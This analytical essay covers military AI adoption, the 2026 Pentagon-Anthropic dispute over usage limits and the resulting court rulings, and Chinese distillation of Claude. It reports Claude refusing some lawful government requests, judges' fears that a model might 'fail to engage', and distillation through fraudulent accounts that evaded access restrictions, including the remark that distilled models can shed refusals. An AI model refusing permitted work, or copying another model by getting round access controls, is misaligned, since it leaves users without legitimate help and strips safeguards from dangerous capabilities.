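Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 tried to move the effort towards combat. It named seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents to help manage battles, and faster conversion of intelligence into weapons. It also said that troops should get the newest models within 30 days of public release, which was optimistic. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February, but it arrived more than six months later, on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Some reports had counted Grok as part of the site since the winter.

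### What AI has changed in targeting

The best evidence that AI has changed military operations comes from Maven. Its current version, the Maven Smart System, is made by the software company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on a shared map, marks possible targets and helps officers pass the ones they approve to a unit that can strike. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, a hundredth as many as GenAI.mil had each week, but they were using it to choose targets and plan operations.

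In 2024 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, studied the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in exercises for several years. The corps believed that about 20 people using it could match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is loose because it sets an exercise against a war. Bloomberg reported the same year that an officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. It also reported that the software correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow, against 84 per cent for soldiers. Image recognition has probably improved since then.

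One of the Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025 measured the speed and quality of military planning, which user counts do not. Battle managers and software proposed ways to attack or defend in simulated situations. The Air Force said the software was up to 90 per cent faster and that the best system's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time. People took about 19 minutes and produced viable plans 48 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the software because the Air Force reported its best system against people's typical performance, and no enemy was trying to deceive either.

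American forces then used such tools, including Claude, in the war with Iran, as Segal notes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operations, said in March 2026 that AI had shortened some tasks from hours or days to seconds. This is strong evidence that the military has integrated AI into targeting, but much weaker evidence that it fought better as a result, because Cooper was praising his own tools and there would need to be an independent check of which targets they got right.

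Horowitz's theory fits this record well. GenAI.mil and Maven help officers do their existing jobs, and neither threatens a powerful group. Cheap drones are a harder test of the theory, because in large numbers they could replace some crewed aircraft. The Pentagon set aside about $1 billion to buy small drones in bulk over roughly two years. For 2026 alone, it requested about $3.5 billion to develop a new crewed fighter, the F-47.

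### China's targets and the PLA's shopping list

China's government has made the spread of AI an official goal. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan's target is for new AI devices, agents and similar products to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

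The plan's emphasis on use in every sector closely matches Ding's argument. Its penetration targets are less helpful because it doesn't define penetration. A phone with an AI assistant that its owner never opens might count. Local officials who want promotion also have a reason to report high numbers. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Like GenAI.mil's figures, that count covers people who used a product and is little evidence of what companies or ministries changed.

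The PLA publishes nothing comparable to GenAI.mil's user numbers, so researchers study its purchases. Military units post many of their unclassified tenders and contract awards online. CSET collected more than 66,000 of these records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. From these it estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is rough because classified contracts are missing and researchers have to decide what counts as AI.

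In 2025 CSET repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned arms companies and their research institutes were the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were newer or smaller companies outside the traditional defence industry. Military-civil fusion was meant to achieve this, and the finding gives some support to Segal's view that the steady relationship between companies and the Party is a Chinese advantage. The contracts are also relevant to Ding and Dafoe's expectation that armies will depend on civilian industry, since the PLA appears to be drawing on a wide range of it.

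PLA tenders have mentioned DeepSeek too. Reuters found a dozen in 2025, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies publish open-weight models, which an army can run on its own closed network.

A tender proves that someone wanted a system, which partly answers the Gillis' question about motive, and an award shows that the PLA chose a supplier. Neither shows that the supplier delivered a working product or that troops use it. Outsiders know less about the PLA's use of AI than about the Pentagon's, and a long list of Chinese contracts is weaker evidence of military use than Maven's record in a war.

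Chinese officers have described many of the obstacles themselves. CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese military experts in Chinese journals and found complaints about poor data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders couldn't trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. These experts may exaggerate to win research money, but their complaints are specific and often repeated.

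Corruption has also slowed purchases. The arms research institute SIPRI found that the revenue of China's largest arms companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, and attributed this to corruption investigations that delayed or cancelled major contracts. The PLA had the money and the motive to buy, but still couldn't get what it wanted on time. This is closer to the inability Horowitz had in mind than a country's absence from a list of adopters would be.

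### Companies adopt faster than they profit

If Ding is right, the larger effects on national power will come through ordinary companies. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 fewer than 4 per cent said they used AI to produce goods or services, and two years later about 9 per cent did. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share nearly doubled to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. By the summer of 2026 it had risen to 22 per cent. Most American businesses still didn't report using AI, although the survey counts a small shop and a large bank equally.

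Large companies have gone further. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year before. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profit may be slow to appear, and companies may pass their savings to customers or spend them on the AI itself. Still, these figures are a reason not to treat adoption as a measure of results.

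Researchers can study the effects more closely in software, where they can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

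One explanation is that writing code is only part of the job. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it. If those steps take as long as before, the extra code mostly waits in a queue. Factories built around steam engines had the same problem with electric motors, and Ding would expect companies to reorganise in time. A less hopeful possibility is that some of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. The flat downloads fit either explanation, and the next few years of releases should help to tell them apart.

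### Where adoption gets stuck

Armies and ministries have the same difficulties as companies, plus secrecy and the risk of killing the wrong people. The first problem is usually data. A model can only use what it can read, and a large military keeps its records in thousands of systems with different formats and access rules. A supply officer who wants to know which trucks will break down may need maintenance records from one system, spare parts records from another and troop movements from a secret network that the model can't reach. Under Hegseth's strategy, units must share their data, but somebody still has to clean it. GenAI.mil's Gemini also draws on stored Google search results to reduce invented answers, and some service members told reporters they worried about web material contaminating their work.

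Software also needs security accreditation before it can run on a Pentagon network, which means an official must accept the risk in writing and grant an authority to operate. The team behind the software must document how it handles passwords, updates, intrusions and much else, and moving to a more secret network usually means more work. At the end of June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, was still only "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. He also wants AI to write much of the accreditation paperwork, which could save months, and Edwards reports that the Pentagon is trying this out. But if a hurried official approves the AI-written documents without reading them, accreditation will no longer be a real security check.

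An accredited system can still perform badly. Ordinary software gives the same result each time, so testers can check it against a list of requirements. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may replace it within months. In war, the enemy also tries to fool the system, and changing conditions can cause trouble, as snow did for Maven. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 staff to 46. In his AI strategy, he argues that moving too slowly is a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned systems. That may be right for a tool that drafts memos, because a reader can easily correct its mistakes, but it's a much more dangerous rule for a tool that proposes targets.

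Armies have few people who understand both the model and the mission well enough to test AI properly. Technology companies pay far more, and Smith reports that the Pentagon has been appealing to patriotism to compete for talent. Horowitz argues that armies must also change their career paths, since officers won't specialise in AI if it hurts their chances of promotion. The US Army created an AI specialty for officers in December 2025, but its first members will take years to reach senior rank, which is one reason to expect the slow change that Ding predicts.

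Buying AI models is hard even for a capable team. The Pentagon plans its budget about two years ahead, and Congress divides the money into categories with their own rules. Developers release new models every few months, so a precise order may describe an obsolete product by the time the money arrives. The 2025 contracts partly avoided this problem by setting spending ceilings and leaving the details until later. The Pentagon now also says it prefers buying commercial products to building its own, which is faster but gives the companies more influence.

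Once a supplier's product is in daily use, replacing it is hard. Gemini was the only frontier model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. One defence official told DefenseScoop that the site was "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". With ChatGPT and Grok added, staff can choose a model when they start a task, but the agents they have already built may behave differently on another model and need testing again. The dependence was worse on the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude was for some time the only frontier model there, so commanders had no approved replacement ready when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use in early 2026.

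## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute the terms of military use, February to December 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits until the autumn of 2025, when it asked Anthropic to drop them. The resulting dispute reached two courts, and much of it concerned how far a supplier can control a model already running on a military network.

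### What a supplier controls after delivery

An AI company can limit how customers use its model through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. If the company hosts the model itself, it can also monitor requests, block some of them and close a customer's account. Finally, it can replace the model with a new version that behaves differently.

Anthropic loses most of its control over Claude on a classified network. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement. Once Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't see the requests, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores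 and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't secretly update the model either, because any change means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one.

| Way of limiting use | Model hosted by the supplier | Claude on a classified network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Supplier can look for breaches | Still binding, but Anthropic can't see a breach |
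| Trained refusals | Work | Work |
| Watching and blocking requests | Supplier can do both | Anthropic can do neither |
| Switching the model off | Supplier can | Anthropic can't |
| New versions | Supplier installs them | Anthropic offers them and the Pentagon decides |

Trained refusals are therefore the only technical limit that remains after a model is delivered. They had sometimes hindered government users. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

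The two exclusions in the Pentagon's terms were only contractual, according to Lin, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Relations were good in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company had already received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

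The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to deal with.

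On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause and said he would declare it a supply chain risk if it refused. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

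At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have forced Amazon to choose between selling cloud services to the Pentagon and hosting Claude for any customer.

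The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next day Hegseth signed determinations against the company under two laws. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

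Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that it had to, because one of the two laws sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims in Lin's court in San Francisco. It told her that the orders could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked what the orders meant for them.

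On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended both social media orders and the designation before her, but left the Pentagon free to change supplier by ordinary means. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime. Through the spring and summer, Anthropic could therefore work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon.

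### Two laws and two rulings

Lin issued a final ruling on 27 August and the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. They reached opposite results, largely because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

Lin read 10 U.S.C. § 3252 as a law against covert, hostile acts. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Unlike most saboteurs, Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued about them for months. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step, since nothing in the record showed that he had considered any milder measure.

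The D.C. Circuit interpreted 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the word doesn't imply bad intent, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains Claude not to do something. The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

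| | Lin on § 3252 | D.C. Circuit on § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When did Anthropic have to be heard? | Before the designation | Prompt notice and a chance to contest it were enough |
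| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

Both courts could be right about the definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the wording of the laws can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, whichever law it uses.

Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin concluded that the Pentagon would not have acted as it did if Anthropic had refused quietly. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because of the refusal itself. That finding is easier to defend for the measure the D.C. Circuit was reviewing, which only kept Claude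 out of Pentagon work. Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by every military contractor, and it is hard to see how either would have protected a weapons system.

The courts also put different weight on what Anthropic can do to its models. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but in Lin's court the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery and dropped the point. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with training, which happens before delivery. Trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Katsas feared that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

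The Pentagon could look for such refusals in advance, since it tests each model on the kinds of task it plans to use it for. Its lawyers answered that testing isn't enough because a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that nobody can inspect it like hardware (Huamani, 2026). At the May hearing, Rao similarly called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). This limits the testing of every supplier's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other AI models in this respect.

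The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train its two exclusions into a military model if the Pentagon refused to put them in the contract, because the company was "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training. Lin saw no grounds for thinking it would do so secretly. Neither court had evidence that Anthropic had ever tried.

### What the government may do now

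The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it cannot stop them from using Claude for other customers. A company that makes both missile and hospital software, for example, can still use Claude for the hospital software. Other federal agencies can also still buy Claude.

Contractors had trouble keeping track of which restrictions applied. After the August ruling, Mondaq told them that the designation was no longer in effect and that they could reconsider their Anthropic contracts. This was true of the designation under § 3252, but the exclusion under § 4713, in force since March, still applied. The D.C. Circuit upheld it a month later.

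The government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's main argument, that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. Varona's (2026) *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also said the ruling exposed American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

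The government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The two sides were still litigating the case nine months after Hegseth's deadline. Congress could also change the law. In July a defence bill included language to stop the Pentagon from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

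### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own exclusions, an officer would have to know the moral views of each company whose software is in a weapon, and those views could change with the next chief executive. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche summarized the government's position in April, writing that the president and the Pentagon control military operations, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

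The practical argument is about reliability in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. During a missile attack there might be only minutes to make the call. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Doubt about whether a tool will work could itself burden planners, because they would have to build a substitute.

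The government's evidence for that doubt was thin, though. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in an exchange with a software contractor, but Michael named no attempt to stop the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the orders of 27 February that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic argues that the maker of a model knows best where it fails. An engineer who thinks a bridge can't carry tanks should refuse to certify it for tanks, even if driving tanks over bridges is legal. On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons is closer to a safety warning than to a veto over strategy. It is the easier of the two exclusions to settle, because the Pentagon and Anthropic could agree on tests and drop the limit once a model passed them.

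The surveillance exclusion would remain however much the models improved. It rests on the view that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. American agencies can already buy some personal data, such as location records, from commercial brokers. Human analysts could read only a little of it, but a model could combine it into a profile of each person. The executive branch also has a large say in what counts as lawful, often in secret. The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress should fix such gaps in the law, because a contract with one company protects nobody from an agency that uses another company's model.

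That reply shows why the right to speak publicly matters. A supplier's refusal changes only its own product unless the supplier explains it publicly, which gives Congress and voters a chance to act. The government told Lin that speech connected with contract negotiations had no constitutional protection. She rejected this argument, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule that the Pentagon may punish a supplier for its opinions.

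The government's argument about elected officials convincingly shows that the Pentagon doesn't have to buy a model with limits it dislikes, which Anthropic never disputed. The Pentagon also has a fair reason to keep such a model out of systems that its contractors build. But the argument doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work, and the government admitted in Lin's court that no law allowed Hegseth to order this.

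The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 is harder to judge. It gives the Pentagon a quick way to remove a product it can't rely on, even when the supplier means well. But almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

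Lin thought it significant that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude just before calling it a danger. The threat is strong evidence that Hegseth didn't expect sabotage. It is weaker evidence against the D.C. Circuit's concern, because a Pentagon that wanted Claude without its restrictions might well have tried to force Anthropic to remove them.

### What the rivals accepted

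Hours after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. The parts of the contract it published allow the models to be used for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said these terms also rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons. But the weapons clause, as first published, applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if those rules changed. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

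OpenAI also said it would keep some technical control. The Pentagon would use its models only through the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters running and its security-cleared staff involved. If this works as described, OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic had but kept more ability to enforce them. In a leaked memo to staff, which Lin's ruling quotes, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken the Pentagon's business from his company, and outsiders can't check either company's account.

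OpenAI's filters could lead to the same legal problem. If a filter blocked an officer's lawful use, OpenAI would be changing how its product works for its own reasons, which is close to what the D.C. Circuit called manipulation. OpenAI faces less legal risk than Anthropic mainly because the Pentagon has agreed to the filters, and the Pentagon could change its mind.

xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems before Hegseth's deadline, according to Axios. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Its contract reportedly said that the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Hegseth's January order would have made it hard for any of them to get more, because it required the clause in every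 new AI contract.

### Whether the Pentagon became less dependent

In February the Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same post, required it to keep supplying the military for up to six months. Replacing Claude took more work than installing another model. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had terminated contracts and faced re-engineering products that contained work done with Claude.

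By the autumn, the Pentagon had more AI suppliers to choose from. At the start of May it had announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to use their AI on classified networks. GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, no longer relied on Gemini alone. Any single supplier would find it harder to insist on its own terms. But the agreements did not guarantee working replacements, and a targeting tool built around Claude would need new tests before officers could trust it with another model.

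The government also kept seeking Anthropic's newest model. In April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it for defensive work. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it within weeks.

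## Copying models through their outputs, 2025 to 2026

On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities by sending it millions of requests. A company can do this without stealing the weights if it has accounts, a list of good questions and its own model to train on the answers.

### How a student learns from a teacher

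In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer chooses prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming, and sends them to the teacher. It collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. If the prompts are varied enough, the student also improves at similar tasks the prompts didn't cover.

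The student learns more if its developer can also see the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity at each step:

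loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more likely wrong answer than Melbourne. A developer who has only the teacher's text must set p to 1 for Canberra and 0 for every other token.

According to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Google researchers developed the version with probabilities in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner runs CSET and was on OpenAI's board until 2023. Commercial APIs return text and at most a few of the probabilities, so outsiders mostly train their models on the answers. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and train the student on the grades.

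Answers are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student model then learns the method as well as the result. DeepSeek published a test of this in January 2025, using an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on a hard American mathematics contest when DeepSeek trained it on practice problems by rewarding correct answers, and 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on worked answers from R1.

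Broad knowledge transfers less well. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had improved little on tasks the answers didn't cover. A model that learns from another's answers still needs its own basic training, which takes most of the chips. Toner therefore describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip some stages of development, mainly by producing training data.

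A distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, may not learn the original's refusals, since thousands of programming answers contain few examples of them. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Distillation is also a normal business practice. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it. The American companies object when rivals use their outputs to build competing models, which their terms of service forbid, and when those rivals use false identities to do it.

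### What the Americans allege

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said when R1 came out that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI formally accused DeepSeek on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House committee on China. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through other companies' services. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride". DeepSeek had not publicly responded by late April, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

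Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail eleven days after OpenAI's memo. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it identified the three companies from network addresses, payment patterns and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the story.

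In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had raised the figure and added other companies. Daily averages are easier to compare because the periods Anthropic gives differ so much in length.

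| Company | Exchanges observed, 2026 | Period | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, rather than as new training data. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers, whom Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese army, had asked for an analysis of surveillance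 footage of one person. If the account is right, an American company was reading Chinese security work that the customer thought it had sent to a Chinese company, which is an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

These claims are unusually specific, but Anthropic holds the records and outsiders can't check who was behind each account. Anthropic also competes with the companies it names and wants tighter chip controls. In its February post, it argued that Chinese models had seemed to overcome those controls more because of copying than innovation.

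The US government then adopted the accusation. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memorandum. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it.

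The agencies also called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. This claim is much harder to establish than the copying itself. In April Toner had found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. The number of requests shows how hard a company tried to copy a model, but it is weak evidence of how much the company's own model improved.

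The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports the advisory's claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for training V3 left out the cost of data acquired by distillation. That data may have cost very little. At OpenAI's late-2024 price of $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output, a billion tokens would have cost $10,000. DeepSeek would have saved the far larger sum OpenAI spent on building a model that could generate them.

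### How much is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic counted exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. A short answer may take 500 tokens, and a long programming answer that includes its reasoning may take 10,000 or more. I've found no average length, so the middle row below assumes 2,000 tokens of useful output per exchange. All three rows assume that the companies kept all the output.

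| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 8 billion | 0.05 per cent |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2 per cent |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1 per cent |

So the copied answers could not have replaced the enormous amount of text from which a model gets its basic knowledge, but they are a large supply of material for the later stages of training. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used 10,750 examples, about half of them translations, to improve a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Sixteen million exchanges is about 1,500 times that number, and 20 times the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest of the February counts, would have been enough for a useful training set if the questions were good.

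### Kimi K3 and Beijing's answer

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Kratsios said the company had built it by distilling Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model. There is little public evidence for this. Anthropic had released Fable only in June and withdrew it for part of that month, so its answers could have contributed only to the last weeks of K3's training. Anthropic reported in September that the great majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt to distill Fable described in the report was by Zhipu, which gave up.

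Kratsios may have evidence he hasn't published. OpenAI has also said that it stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and traced part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot could have both improved the architecture and copied Claude, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

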